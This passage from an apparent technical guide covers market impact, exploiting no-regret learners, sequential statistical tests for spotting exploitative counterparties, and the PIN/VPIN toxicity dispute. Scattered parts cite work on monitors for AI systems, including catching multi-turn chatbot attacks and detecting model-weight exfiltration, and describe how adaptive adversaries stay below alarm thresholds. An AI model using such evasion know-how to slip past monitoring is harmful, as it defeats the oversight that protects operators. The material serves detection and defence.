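The proportional rule does not describe all markets. The price effect of a large order is commonly found to grow with the square root of its size, so an order four times as large moves the price about twice as far. *A Fully Consistent, Minimal Model for Non-linear Market Impact* (Donier, Bonart and colleagues, 2014) presents a model that reproduces this pattern and proves that it allows no price manipulation. In the model, the price's path depends on whether earlier trading continues, stops or reverses, rather than each trade moving the price by a fixed, permanent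 amount. An agent can therefore use a square-root rule safely in some designs, but not if it permanently shifts its quotes by the square root of each order's size.

### Why learning from experience is not enough

Instead of following fixed rules, an agent could learn from its own results which actions are profitable. The standard test for such a learner is regret, the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by choosing the single best action every time. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. A counterparty can still exploit a no-regret learner by arranging the rounds so that the learner does badly even though its average regret shrinks towards zero.

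Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) show in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* how a seller can do this to a buyer that favours whichever bid has earned the most so far. They call such learners mean-based and show that several widely used no-regret algorithms are mean-based.

In the paper's example, scaled here to 1,200 rounds, an item is worth $0.25 to the buyer in half the rounds, $0.50 in a quarter and $1 in the other quarter. The buyer keeps a separate record of its results for each value. It can bid zero and get nothing, or bid $1 and get the item at a price it learns only afterwards. The seller could earn $300 by charging the best fixed price throughout. Instead, it gives the item away for the first 600 rounds and then charges $1.

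The buyer learns in the first half that bidding $1 is profitable. When the item is worth $0.50, the buyer gains $0.50 per round in the first half and loses $0.50 per round in the second. Its total gain from bidding $1 at that value stays above zero until the very end, so it keeps bidding. When the item is worth $0.25, the buyer gains $0.25 per round in the first half and loses $0.75 per round in the second, so its total reaches zero after round 800 and it stops bidding $1. The seller collects $200 between rounds 601 and 800, when the buyer always buys, and another $200 afterwards, when the buyer buys half the time, for a total of $400.

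The buyer still has no regret. In the rounds when the item was worth $0.50, the buyer broke even overall, the same as if it had never bid. A more elaborate version of the scheme takes almost all of the $600 the item is worth to the buyer over the 1,200 rounds. Refusing to bid more than the item is worth prevents the worst of this, but the seller can still make $350 by starting with a high minimum price and lowering it later.

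When the price jumps to $1, the buyer can't tell whether the high prices are permanent or a passing anomaly. Braverman and colleagues argue that the need to stop would be obvious only to someone who knows the seller's plan.

They also propose that the buyer compare its results with what it would have earned by bidding as it did when the item was worth less to it, as well as with what each fixed bid would have earned. When the item is worth $0.50, this comparison would show that the buyer should have stopped after round 800, as it did when the item was worth $0.25. Against a buyer that learns this way, the seller can do essentially no better than the $300 from the best fixed price.

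Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, extend the analysis from auctions to other repeated games. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a player could earn in one round by announcing its strategy first and letting the other side choose its best reply. Under mild conditions, a player can earn about this much per round against any no-regret learner. It can sometimes earn more against mean-based learners.

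Their example gives the learner three actions and the exploiter two. Each cell shows the exploiter's payoff and then the learner's.

| Exploiter's action | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, slightly above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The exploiter's Stackelberg value is zero, but it can earn more by playing Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. In the first half, the learner settles on Left, which pays slightly more than Right, while Mid builds up a record of 500 lost points. When the exploiter switches to Bottom, Left starts to lose and the learner soon abandons it. Mid is now the best choice, but its past losses still outweigh its new gains, so the learner plays Right for nearly all of the remaining rounds. The exploiter gains 2 points in each of those rounds, which averages about 1 point a round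 over the whole game.

The learner again has almost no regret, because none of its three actions would have earned much more than zero if played in all 1,000 rounds. Yet it could have earned about 500 points by playing Mid instead of Right in the second half. Swap regret measures this loss by comparing each action the learner played with the alternatives, over only the rounds in which it played that action. Deng and colleagues prove that a learner whose average swap regret shrinks to zero limits the exploiter to the Stackelberg value in the long run. An existing method can turn any no-regret algorithm into one with this stronger property.

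Ordinary no-regret learning is enough if the learner has only two actions, or if the two sides' payoffs always add up to the same amount. Bargaining usually meets neither condition, since an agent can make many offers and both sides lose when a good deal falls through.

An operator can use the same idea to check an agent's past decisions. The operator groups the deals by what the agent did, such as accepting the first offer or holding its price, and checks whether another response would have earned more within each group. This works only when the operator can estimate what the other response would have earned, which is easier for a posted price than for a negotiation. Another response might also have earned more for reasons other than exploitation, such as a chance change in market conditions.

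These results apply to particular learning algorithms, and language-model agents need not follow any of them. But a language model told to repeat whatever has had the highest average payoff so far would be mean-based, and open to the same two-stage plan. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) argues that computing the best play against learners can be intractable, but the counterparty does not need the best play. In both examples above, it needs to change its behaviour only once, halfway through.

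### What happens in simulated markets

Simulations show how trading programs behave when no one has solved for the best strategy in advance. In the experiments by Colliard and colleagues described earlier, the two learning programs charged more than enough to cover their losses to informed customers. With the share worth either 0 or 4, the break-even price was 2.68, but the programs settled at an average of 4.97. If both charged 5, each earned an average of 0.30 per customer, and either could have earned 0.59 by charging 4.90 instead. The profit at 4.90 had a standard deviation of 1.71, which made the difference hard to detect.

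The researchers also ran a version in which two customers arrived in turn before the programs learned the value of the share. The programs raised their price by more than the Glosten–Milgrom rule prescribes when the first customer bought, and lowered it by less than the rule prescribes when the first customer declined. As a result, the second customer faced a higher price on average than the first, although the rule prescribes a lower one.

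A price manipulator looks for this kind of overreaction. The customers in the experiment couldn't exploit it, because each could buy only one share, could not sell, and never returned. The study therefore shows that simple programs can learn to price against informed customers who act openly on their information, but it did not test them against customers who hide their information or manipulate prices.

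Colliard and colleagues also describe a study by Dou and others in which the informed traders were the learning programs, in a market like Kyle's. When there was more noise in the market, these traders learned by trial and error to place smaller orders, and they made larger profits.

*When AI Trading Agents Compete* (Jafree, Jain and Firoozye, 2025) studies the reverse case, in which the market maker is the better-informed side and its counterparty is a program that executes a large order on a fixed schedule. Investors often split large orders into equal slices, traded at regular intervals, to move the price less, but a regular schedule is easy to predict. In the main test, the program traded about one unit a second, adding roughly 5 percent to the market's volume.

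The researchers trained the market maker by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. They told it whether a scheduled order was present and whether that order was to buy or sell. They then tested it in 20 simulated sessions with scheduled purchases and 20 with scheduled sales. The order started halfway through each session. They measured its results by the Sharpe ratio, which is average profit relative to how much the profit varies.

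| Scheduled order | Market maker's Sharpe ratio before the order | During the order |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | 39.63 | 150.43 |
| Selling | 38.18 | −4.96 |

The market maker learned to profit from scheduled purchases by holding more of the asset while the order pushed the price up. It didn't learn to hold less during scheduled sales, and kept holding the asset while the price fell. More training didn't fix this. After 246 training sessions, it held about the same amount whether the order was buying or selling, so the researchers tested the version from session 140.

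An earlier version of the market maker had no information about the scheduled order. Against a much heavier order, which traded almost twice as much as the rest of the market, its Sharpe ratio fell to −95.89 for purchases and −92.33 for sales. A large, one-sided order can therefore cause heavy losses for an agent that doesn't recognise it, even if the trader behind it has no private information about the asset's value.

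The market maker's profits on scheduled purchases did not show up as a cost to the scheduled program. That program's slippage, the difference between the price it paid and the market price when it started, was 7.05 hundredths of a percent without the trained market maker and 0.24 with it. For sales, slippage fell from 10.36 to 2.31. Part of the drop may come from the test itself, since the scheduled program traded for half as long as in the comparison. Jafree and colleagues suggest the market maker may have earned its profit by steadying prices or managing its holdings better. An operator who saw only the market maker's rising profits could have wrongly concluded that it was exploiting the scheduled order.

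## Statistical tests that separate exploitation from bad luck

An operator who suspects a counterparty has to decide whether its results are too good to be luck. In the simplest test, the counterparty wins a deal if the market price has moved in its favour ten seconds later. An ordinary counterparty should win about half the time.

A standard significance test on a counterparty's wins assumes the data will be checked only once. An operator who repeats the test after every deal will eventually get a "significant" result against any counterparty, however honest, because every long record contains lucky runs. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace warnings about this mistake back to the 1940s. They cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56 percent of whom admitted to checking whether their results were significant before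 deciding whether to collect more data.

### Wald's sequential test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced the sequential probability ratio test, which lets an operator check the record after every deal. The operator picks two win rates to compare, say 50 percent for an ordinary counterparty and 80 percent for an exploiter, and tracks the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the record would be at an 80 percent win rate than at 50 percent. The ratio starts at 1. Each win multiplies it by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each loss by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. These updates are the same as in the earlier example of a returning counterparty, but the operator doesn't need to estimate how many counterparties are informed.

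Wald's test flags a counterparty when the likelihood ratio rises to an upper threshold and clears it when the ratio falls to a lower one. If the operator accepts falsely flagging one in 1,000 ordinary counterparties and missing one exploiter in ten, the upper threshold is 0.9/0.001, or 900, and the lower is 0.1/0.999, or about 0.1. Clearing an ordinary counterparty then takes about a dozen deals on average. Developers can use the same test on an AI agent itself. In an example from *AgentAssay* (2026), a developer checks whether an agent still passes 90 percent of its trials. A fixed-size test takes about 109 trials, while Wald's takes about 52 on average if the agent still meets that rate.

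Clearing a counterparty permanently is risky because it may behave well for a dozen deals and then exploit the agent. The operator can instead drop the lower limit, keep testing, and flag the counterparty if the ratio ever reaches 1,000. An ordinary counterparty has at most a one in 1,000 chance of ever being flagged.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which makes it easy to estimate how long detection takes. A win adds 0.470 to the logarithm of the ratio and a loss subtracts 0.916, so a counterparty that wins 80 percent of its deals adds an average of 0.8 × 0.470 − 0.2 × 0.916 = 0.193 per deal. The alarm line is the logarithm of 1,000, or 6.908, so reaching it takes about 6.908/0.193 ≈ 36 deals. For a counterparty that wins 55 percent of its deals, the factors are 1.1 and 0.9, and the average gain is only 0.00501 per deal.

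| Counterparty's win rate | Average evidence per deal | Average deals to detection |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.193 | 36 |
| 70% | 0.0823 | 84 |
| 60% | 0.0201 | 343 |
| 55% | 0.00501 | 1,379 |

Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove that no test with the same false-alarm limit that is sure to catch the exploiter eventually can need fewer deals on average. Individual cases vary widely. A counterparty that wins 80 percent of deals could trigger the alarm after 15 straight wins, or only after far more than 36 deals.

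Better-informed traders can have only a small advantage. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) examines trades on Polymarket, where people bet on real-world events. Large trades by the first traders to act, which the study treats as likely to be informed, were right 52.3 percent of the time, compared with a baseline of 50.2 percent. Detecting that advantage in a single account would take about 7,800 independent trades, though some accounts in the group may have a much larger advantage.

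### Detecting a change part-way through

Suppose a counterparty wins half of its first 100 deals and then buys a faster news feed. The logarithm of Wald's ratio falls by an average of 0.223 per deal over those 100 deals, so the logarithm is about −22 when the exploitation starts. Detection then takes about 150 more deals, instead of the 36 it would take if the logarithm started at zero.

The statistician E. S. Page published a solution in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. It adds up the same scores but restarts from zero whenever the total would turn negative:

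new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + score of the latest deal)

The counterparty can't build up credit with ordinary deals, so the operator catches it within about 36 deals of the change, on average.

Even an ordinary counterparty will eventually set off a false alarm. With the line at 6.908, the first one takes at least 1,000 deals on average, and several thousand in this example. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026), which applies CUSUM to AI models in radio networks, shows that the average wait for a false alarm grows at least exponentially with the height of the line. Here, raising the line by 2.3 makes false alarms about ten times rarer and delays detection by only about 12 deals.

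*SafeDream* (2026) uses CUSUM to protect a chatbot, adding up risk scores over a conversation to catch attacks whose individual messages look harmless. *Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs* (2026) uses a simpler rule that flags a teammate after more than three suspicious rounds. A fixed count suits short interactions because false suspicions accumulate over time. If the detector wrongly suspects an honest teammate in 5 percent of rounds, the rule will flag that teammate after 80 rounds on average.

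### Tests based on betting

Suppose the operator starts with $1 and bets at even odds on each deal that the counterparty will win. If the counterparty wins only half the time, no betting strategy has an expected profit, and the chance that the pot ever reaches $1,000 is at most one in 1,000. Jean Ville proved this limit in 1939. Statisticians call the size of the pot an e-value, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 when nothing is wrong.

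If the operator stakes 60 percent of the pot each time, a win multiplies the pot by 1.6 and a loss by 0.4. This is Wald's test without the lower limit, as Brannath and Fischer point out in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026). The operator can also change the stake as results come in, provided it fixes each stake before seeing the next result. It should never stake the whole pot, because a single loss would permanently erase all the evidence. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) caps its bets so that no single observation can cut the evidence by more than half. The paper tests whether a server running a language model departs from its prescribed output unusually often, which could mean someone is smuggling out the model.

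The right stake depends on how often the counterparty wins. With a 60 percent stake, the pot tends to shrink against a counterparty that wins 55 percent of deals, so the operator would probably never detect that counterparty. The operator can instead split the dollar, betting 50 cents with a 60 percent stake and 50 cents with a 10 percent stake. Either half must then grow 2,000-fold to raise the alarm by itself. Detection takes about 39 deals instead of 36 for a counterparty that wins 80 percent of deals, and about 1,520 instead of 1,379 for one that wins 55 percent.

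A test that counts only wins and losses ignores their size, so a counterparty could evade it by deliberately losing many small deals and winning a few large ones. The operator can instead bet on how much money the counterparty gains. Suppose the counterparty can't gain or lose more than $10 on any deal, and an ordinary counterparty gains nothing on average. The operator can stake half the pot and scale the result in proportion to the counterparty's gain or loss, so that a $10 gain multiplies the pot by 1.5 and a $1 loss multiplies it by 0.95.

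A counterparty that knows the test can also stay just below its alarm threshold. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves that the limit on such an adversary's gain grows roughly with the square root of the number of attempts. For 10,000 even bets and a false-alarm rate of at most one in 1,000, the limit is roughly 200 wins above the expected 5,000.

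### Choosing the benchmark

Few deals are exactly even bets. A Polymarket contract that costs 35 cents pays $1 if an event happens, so a buyer should win about 35 percent of the time. Hospitals face the same problem when they compare surgeons whose patients differ in risk. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, describes a version of CUSUM that gives every patient a separate expected risk of death. Applied to deals, let p be the benchmark chance of a win and R the factor by which an exploiter raises the odds of winning. The likelihood ratio then changes as follows:

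after a win, multiply by R / (1 − p + Rp)

after a loss, multiply by 1 / (1 − p + Rp)

These are 1.6 and 0.4 when R = 4 and p = 0.5. For the 35-cent contract they are 1.95 and 0.49, so a win counts for more.

A bet's price can be a poor benchmark for how often it should win. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* covers bets of at least $2,500 at 35 cents or less. In political markets, 25 percent of these bets won, which is unremarkable against a benchmark of 35 percent, but across the whole platform only 14 percent won. The difference is consistent with informed betting, though political markets may also have less accurate prices.

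Comparing counterparties with each other matters most when the agent loses to everyone. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a deployed system's behaviour can drift when its model, tools or rules change. Suppose an update leaves an agent quoting stale prices, and all its counterparties start winning 60 percent of their deals. An operator who tests against a 50 percent benchmark would flag an ordinary counterparty after about 340 deals. If the operator uses everyone else's 60 percent as the benchmark, an ordinary counterparty no longer looks suspicious, and about 75 deals are still enough to detect one that wins 80 percent of the time. If no counterparty stands out, the operator should fix the agent.

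The comparison group should leave out the counterparty under test and cover similar deals made at about the same time. If exploiters make up most of the group, exploitation will look normal.

Small errors in the benchmark matter when the advantage is small. If ordinary counterparties win 53 percent of deals and the operator tests for a 55 percent win rate against a benchmark of 50 percent, the operator will eventually flag all of them, after about 7,000 deals on average.

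Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, had a similar problem when testing whether an AI agent's run was heading for failure. They had to estimate the likelihood ratio, and an alarm threshold based on Ville's inequality gave 41 percent false alarms on one set of questions, slightly above the 40 percent limit. They then replayed the test on runs known to have succeeded and set the threshold from the highest ratio in each. This reduced false alarms to 31 percent while catching 78 percent of failing runs. An operator could do the same with past counterparties known to be honest, but by the paper's formula, being 95 percent sure of meeting a one-in-1,000 false alarm limit takes almost 3,000 of them.

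A counterparty's early deals are a poor benchmark if the counterparty exploited the agent from the start. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar problem with using CUSUM to detect declining performance in language models. The best configuration in one test caught only 6.7 percent of the changes, because performance had been falling since the first turn, which left no clean period for comparison.

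A late benchmark delays the alarm. Suppose a counterparty wins 80 percent of its deals, makes five deals a day, and the agent learns each result after 30 days. The alarm comes after about 37 days, when the counterparty has made about 185 deals, instead of the 36 it would have made if the agent learned results immediately. The operator should score every deal after the same delay, because results that arrive quickly may differ from those that arrive slowly.

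If the operator never learns the true results and relies on a reviewer with the 30 percent error rate used earlier, detecting a counterparty that wins 80 percent of its deals takes about 240 deals instead of 36.

Poor labels also make it hard to tell whether a detector works. *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) simulated abuse of a language-model service, including campaigns run from many accounts. Its detector scored 0.993 out of 1 against the true labels but only 0.313 against the labels a real safety team would have.

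### Many counterparties, many accounts and shared causes

A one-in-1,000 limit on false alarms for each counterparty still allows up to ten among 10,000 ordinary counterparties. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* describes a system that monitored 135 English hospital trusts for 122 types of diagnosis or procedure, with a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm per year for each type at each trust. That allows up to 17 false alarms a year, or 49 over the three-year study, during which the system produced 255 alerts in total.

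To keep the chance of any false alarm among 10,000 counterparties below 1 percent, the operator can raise the likelihood ratio required to flag each one to 1,000,000. Detection then takes twice as long as with a threshold of 1,000, about 72 deals for a counterparty that wins 80 percent of its deals and 2,760 for one that wins 55 percent.

A less strict approach limits the average share of flagged counterparties that are innocent. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes the e-Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which does this. With 10,000 counterparties and a 10 percent limit, flagging only one requires an e-value of at least 100,000. If 100 counterparties have e-values of at least 1,000, the operator can flag all of them.

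An exploiter can also spread its deals over many accounts. Suppose three accounts have each won five deals out of five. Each has a ratio of only 10.5, but the product of the three ratios is 1,153, enough for an alarm. However, about 310 of 10,000 ordinary accounts would also win their first five deals, and any three of them would trigger the same alarm. The operator therefore has to group accounts by other evidence, such as shared payment details, before looking at their results. Conversely, *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that several people may share one Polymarket account, which could mix an exploiter's wins with other people's ordinary results.

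Deals that share a cause, like the parts of the split order described earlier, should count as one. If a counterparty buys the same stock 20 times in a minute and wins all 20 deals together, counting them separately would multiply the ratio by about 12,000 instead of 1.6.

*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes a study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts by Gomez-Cram and colleagues. To account for shared causes, they kept the size, price and timing of each account's bets but randomised the direction 10,000 times, treating all bets on the same event as a group. They classed an account as skilled if its real profit beat at least 95 percent of the random versions, and 3.14 percent of accounts qualified. That share alone is little evidence of skill, since up to 5 percent of accounts with no skill could pass by luck. Stronger evidence is that 44 percent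 of the skilled accounts qualified again on events the researchers had held back. Ranking accounts by profit would have been a poor way to find skill, since only 12 percent of the most profitable accounts were skilled, according to ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket*.

The test covered only accounts that had bet on at least ten events, so it could not catch someone who opens an account for a single bet. Nechepurenko mentions six new accounts that made about $1.2 million betting on one military strike in October 2024. An operator has to find accounts like these by other signs, such as their age and the timing of their bets.

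### Weighing false alarms against late ones

A higher alarm line means fewer false alarms but larger losses before detection. Suppose an agent has 1,000 counterparties, and 50 of them win 80 percent of even $10 bets. Until the operator bans them, these 50 each cost the agent an average of $6 per deal. Mistakenly banning any of the other 950 costs the agent $500 in future fees. The table uses the maximum false-alarm rate and the average time to detection for each alarm line.

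| Ratio that triggers a ban | Cost of false alarms | Losses before detection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $23,750 | $4,660 | $28,410 |
| 100 | $4,750 | $7,170 | $11,920 |
| 300 | $1,580 | $8,880 | $10,460 |
| 1,000 | $480 | $10,750 | $11,230 |
| 1,000,000 | $0 | $21,500 | $21,500 |

The total cost is lowest at a ratio of about 300, but the operator doesn't need to be precise, since any threshold between 100 and 1,000 costs at most 14 percent more. A threshold of 20, which matches the usual 5 percent significance level, costs more than two and a half times as much. If the operator responds to an alarm with smaller trade limits instead of a ban, a false alarm might cost only $50, and the best threshold falls to about 30.

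## Toxicity measures for anonymous order flow

The tests in the previous section need a separate record for each counterparty. On many exchanges, however, orders are anonymous, and an agent quoting prices there sees only a stream of purchases and sales. Economists have tried to estimate from such streams how much of the trading is informed. Their two best-known measures, PIN and VPIN, are based on the idea that informed traders all buy on good news and all sell on bad news, while uninformed purchases and sales roughly cancel out. One-sided trading should therefore indicate informed trading.

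### PIN: the informed share from daily counts

Easley, Kiefer, O'Hara and Paperman (1996) developed PIN, the probability of informed trading. In their model, each day there is a probability α that some traders learn news about the share before trading starts. The news is bad with probability δ and good otherwise. Uninformed traders place an average of ε buy orders and ε sell orders every day. On news days, informed traders add an average of µ orders, all of them buy orders if the news is good and sell orders if it is bad.

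Suppose α is 0.4, δ is 0.5, ε is 40 and µ is 50.

| Kind of day | Share of days | Average purchases | Average sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| No news | 60% | 40 | 40 |
| Good news | 20% | 90 | 40 |
| Bad news | 20% | 40 | 90 |

Averaged over all days, there are 0.4 × 50 = 20 informed orders a day and 80 uninformed ones. PIN is the informed share of the total:

PIN = αµ / (αµ + 2ε) = 20 / (20 + 80) = 0.2

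An operator has only the number of purchases and sales on each past day. It estimates the four parameters by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the recorded counts most probable. The probability of a day with B purchases and S sales is the sum of three terms:

no news: (1 − α) × P(B, ε) × P(S, ε)

good news: α(1 − δ) × P(B, ε + µ) × P(S, ε)

bad news: αδ × P(B, ε) × P(S, ε + µ)

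P(n, r) is the Poisson probability of exactly n orders when the average is r. A computer multiplies the daily sums together and searches for the parameter values that give the largest product. Easley and colleagues explain that the usual level of trading determines ε, the excess on unusual days determines µ, and the number of unusual days determines α and δ.

If good and bad news are equally likely, the first spread of the day equals PIN times the gap between the share's high and low values. For a share worth $110 after good news and $90 after bad, a PIN of 0.2 gives a spread of $4, with quotes of $98 and $102, as in the earlier example with 20 percent informed customers.

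PIN is an average over many days, however. In the example, 38 percent of orders are informed on a news day and none are on other days. An agent could use the fitted model to judge a single day, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that uninformed trading follows a Poisson distribution and so varies little. On a day with 40 sales and 60 purchases, the model gives an 8 percent probability of good news. Five more purchases raise it to 83 percent. On an unusually busy day with 90 purchases and 90 sales, the model gives a probability of news of almost 100 percent, although trading was balanced, because 180 orders are far more than it predicts from uninformed traders alone.

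Kiefer and colleagues found that PIN is lower for heavily traded shares. Before it has any data of its own, an agent that starts quoting a rarely traded share should therefore expect a larger fraction of the orders it receives to come from informed traders.

### VPIN: a faster version

A daily estimate comes too late for a market maker who holds a position for minutes. Easley and colleagues designed VPIN, the volume-synchronized probability of informed trading, to update many times a day without searching for hidden parameters. They tested it mainly on E-mini S&P 500 futures, contracts on the US stock index, which traded about 2,200 times in an average ten minutes.

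The method replaces days with buckets, each holding the same volume of trades. Easley and colleagues set the size at one fiftieth of an average day's volume. On a quiet day fewer than 50 buckets fill up, and on a busy day many more do, so the measure updates faster when more is happening. VPIN is the average imbalance over the last n buckets of size V:

VPIN = sum of |purchases − sales| in each bucket / (n × V)

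The average imbalance in a period is roughly αµ, and the average number of trades is αµ + 2ε, so the ratio of the two approximates PIN. The match is not exact because purchases and sales also differ by chance. In the PIN example, they would differ by about seven on an average day without news, and the ratio would be 0.24 instead of 0.2.

Public trade records usually don't show whether the buyer or the seller started a trade. Easley and colleagues therefore infer it from price changes, a method they call bulk classification. They divide trading into one-minute bars and measure each bar's price change in standard deviations of such changes. They then count a share of the bar's volume as purchases, equal to the share of a normal distribution that lies below that price change. This is 50 percent if the price did not move, 84 percent if it rose by one standard deviation, and 16 percent if it fell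 by one.

Suppose a bucket holds 1,000 contracts, and trading is so fast that each of the last five buckets filled within a single bar.

| Bucket | Price change, in standard deviations | Counted as purchases | Counted as sales | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.52 | 700 | 300 | 400 |
| 2 | −0.25 | 400 | 600 | 200 |
| 3 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 4 | +1.04 | 850 | 150 | 700 |
| 5 | −0.52 | 300 | 700 | 400 |

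The imbalances add up to 1,700, so VPIN is 1,700 / 5,000 = 0.34. If the next bucket has an imbalance of 200, it replaces the first bucket and VPIN falls to 0.30. Buying in one bucket does not offset selling in another, and a high VPIN does not indicate which way the price will move.

Every imbalance in this table is calculated from the size of a price change, without data on who was buying. The main question in a long dispute over VPIN became whether it measures informed trading or just recent price volatility.

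### The dispute over the Flash Crash

On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes, with the Dow Jones index down almost 1,000 points at its lowest. *The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'* (Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, 2011) argued that order flow had become increasingly toxic in the hours and days before, and that VPIN had captured this. It proposed a futures contract based on VPIN that market makers could use to manage their risk.

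Easley and colleagues reported in 2012 that when the price of the E-mini contract moved by more than 0.75 percent within one bucket, VPIN had been in the top quarter of its range just beforehand in over 84 percent of cases. However, most high readings were followed by no large move in the next bucket. In June 2011 the price of natural gas futures fell 8.1 percent within seconds while VPIN was low. Press reports blamed a typing error or a faulty program, so Easley and colleagues take the low reading as a sign that VPIN can separate toxic trading from accidents. They disclose a financial interest because they have applied for a patent on the measure.

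Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, recalculated VPIN from a complete record of E-mini trades between January 2008 and July 2010. They found that the original version, which counts all the trades in a one-minute bar as purchases if the price rose and as sales if it fell, stood at about 0.53 just before the crash. It had been higher on 26 earlier days, or about once a month, and reached its record only after the crash had subsided. With bulk classification, VPIN had exceeded its pre-crash level on 49 earlier days.

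Researchers have traced much of VPIN's movement to the speed of trading. In their illustration, 1,000 contracts trade over six one-minute bars, with the first three bars counted as purchases and the last three as sales. The two halves are equal, so the imbalance is zero. If the same trades happen in the same order and at the same prices but four times as fast, they fill only two bars, of 800 and 200 contracts, and the imbalance is 0.6. At six times the speed they all fall within one bar, and the imbalance is 1, the maximum. If bars had equal volume and directions set by coin toss, the average imbalance would be 0.27 with eight bars in a bucket and 0.5 with two.

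To see whether the direction of trades added anything, Andersen and Bondarenko built a benchmark that uses only the number of bars in each bucket and assumes random directions. They compared how well the measures predicted price volatility over the next 50 buckets, about a day of trading. The VIX in the table is an index of expected volatility calculated from option prices.

| Predictor used alone | Variation in later volatility explained |
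|---|---|
| VPIN, original version | 8% |
| Benchmark with random directions | 27% |
| Trading volume over the past day | 34% |
| VPIN with bulk classification | 39% |
| VIX | 78% |

The original VPIN predicted volatility less well than the same calculation with randomised trade directions. Bulk VPIN predicted volatility better than trading volume did, but it is calculated partly from recent price changes. Volatile periods tend to continue, so those price changes may explain its advantage.

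A later paper, *Assessing Measures of Order Flow Toxicity via Perfect Trade Classification* (Andersen and Bondarenko, 2013), tests this explanation directly. It uses exchange records from 2006 to 2011 that show the best bid and ask before each trade, which identify the side that started more than 99.95 percent of trades. After controlling for volume and recent volatility, the paper found that bulk VPIN no longer predicted volatility. VPIN calculated from the correct trade directions tended to be low before volatile periods, the opposite of what its originators had found. This may be partly because purchases and sales alternate more quickly in turbulent markets, so they cancel out within each bucket.

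Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014), who developed VPIN, reject the criticism in their rejoinder, also titled *VPIN and the Flash Crash*. They accuse their critics of attacking "a methodology we do not advocate" and cite independent research that supports VPIN. They also argue that isolated higher readings in the past don't matter, because VPIN had stayed above its 99th percentile for more than an hour before the crash.

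Andersen and Bondarenko (2013), in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute*, reply that the published version of their critique also covers bulk VPIN. They calculate that bulk VPIN was only at its 79th percentile an hour before the crash and at its 95th when the crash began. They add that a high percentile is less rare than it sounds when a measure updates 50 times a day, and that bulk VPIN rose above its 99th percentile on 3.1 percent of days. An operator who set an alarm at that level would get about eight a year, nearly all of them without a crash.

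Other researchers' tests of VPIN have had mixed results. A team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where López de Prado was an affiliate, tried 16,000 versions of VPIN on many futures contracts. With well-chosen settings, readings above the 99th percentile preceded above-average volatility 93 percent of the time. Andersen and Bondarenko point out that the team did not compare VPIN with any other predictor. When they checked volatility itself, days above its 95th percentile were always followed by above-average volatility. They used only daily data on the S&P 500 contract, so the two success rates are not directly comparable, but their result shows that a 93 percent success rate means little without a benchmark.

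Kang, Kwon and Kim found in *Flow Toxicity of High Frequency Trading and Its Impact on Price Volatility* that VPIN strongly predicts short-term volatility in Korean stock-index futures. They also found that the side bulk classification identifies as the initiator trades at better prices than the side that actually started the trade, which is a new argument for the method. This matters because an informed trader may place a standing order and wait for others to accept it. Anyone who assumes the initiator is the informed side would then pick the wrong side, even with a perfectly accurate record of who started each trade.

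Chakrabarty, Pascual and Shkilko studied hundreds of US shares and found that bulk classification put at least 20.3 percent of volume on the wrong side, compared with 9.2 percent for a simple rule that judges each trade by whether its price rose or fell from the last one. According to Andersen and Bondarenko, VPIN also correctly identified more toxic periods with the simple rule (91 to 93 percent) than with bulk classification (64 to 70 percent). However, the study defined toxic periods by the true imbalance of trades, so it assumes that imbalance and toxicity are the same thing.

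VPIN's critics have the stronger argument on prediction, since an operator can measure volume and volatility directly and gains little from a mixture of the two. But how well VPIN forecasts volatility does not establish whether it detects informed trading. Testing that requires trades that someone has identified as informed.

### Tests on trades known to be informed

US disclosure rules make some informed trades public. An investor who acquires more than 5 percent of a listed company and wants to influence its management must soon file a form called Schedule 13D, which lists every trade from the previous 60 days. These investors, known as activists, have valuable private information while they are buying, because they know they will soon press for changes that could raise the company's value.

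*Do Prices Reveal the Presence of Informed Trading?* (Collin-Dufresne and Fos, 2015) used these filings to test standard measures of adverse selection. The sample in the 2012 draft consists of 1,725 filings from 2001 to 2010. The average activist bought a stake worth about $30 million in a company worth $404 million and gained $1.13 million. From ten days before the filing to one day after it, the shares rose about 6 percent more than the market.

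The measures were lower on the days when activists bought, although they should have been higher if they worked. Measured price impact, an estimate of Kyle's λ, was almost 30 percent below its average. The Amihud measure, which divides the size of a day's price change by the value traded, was more than 45 percent lower. PIN also indicated less informed trading. The activists were large enough to notice, since they accounted for 10 to 15 percent of trading volume as the filing date approached. Their purchases also moved prices, as the shares beat the market on the days when they bought.

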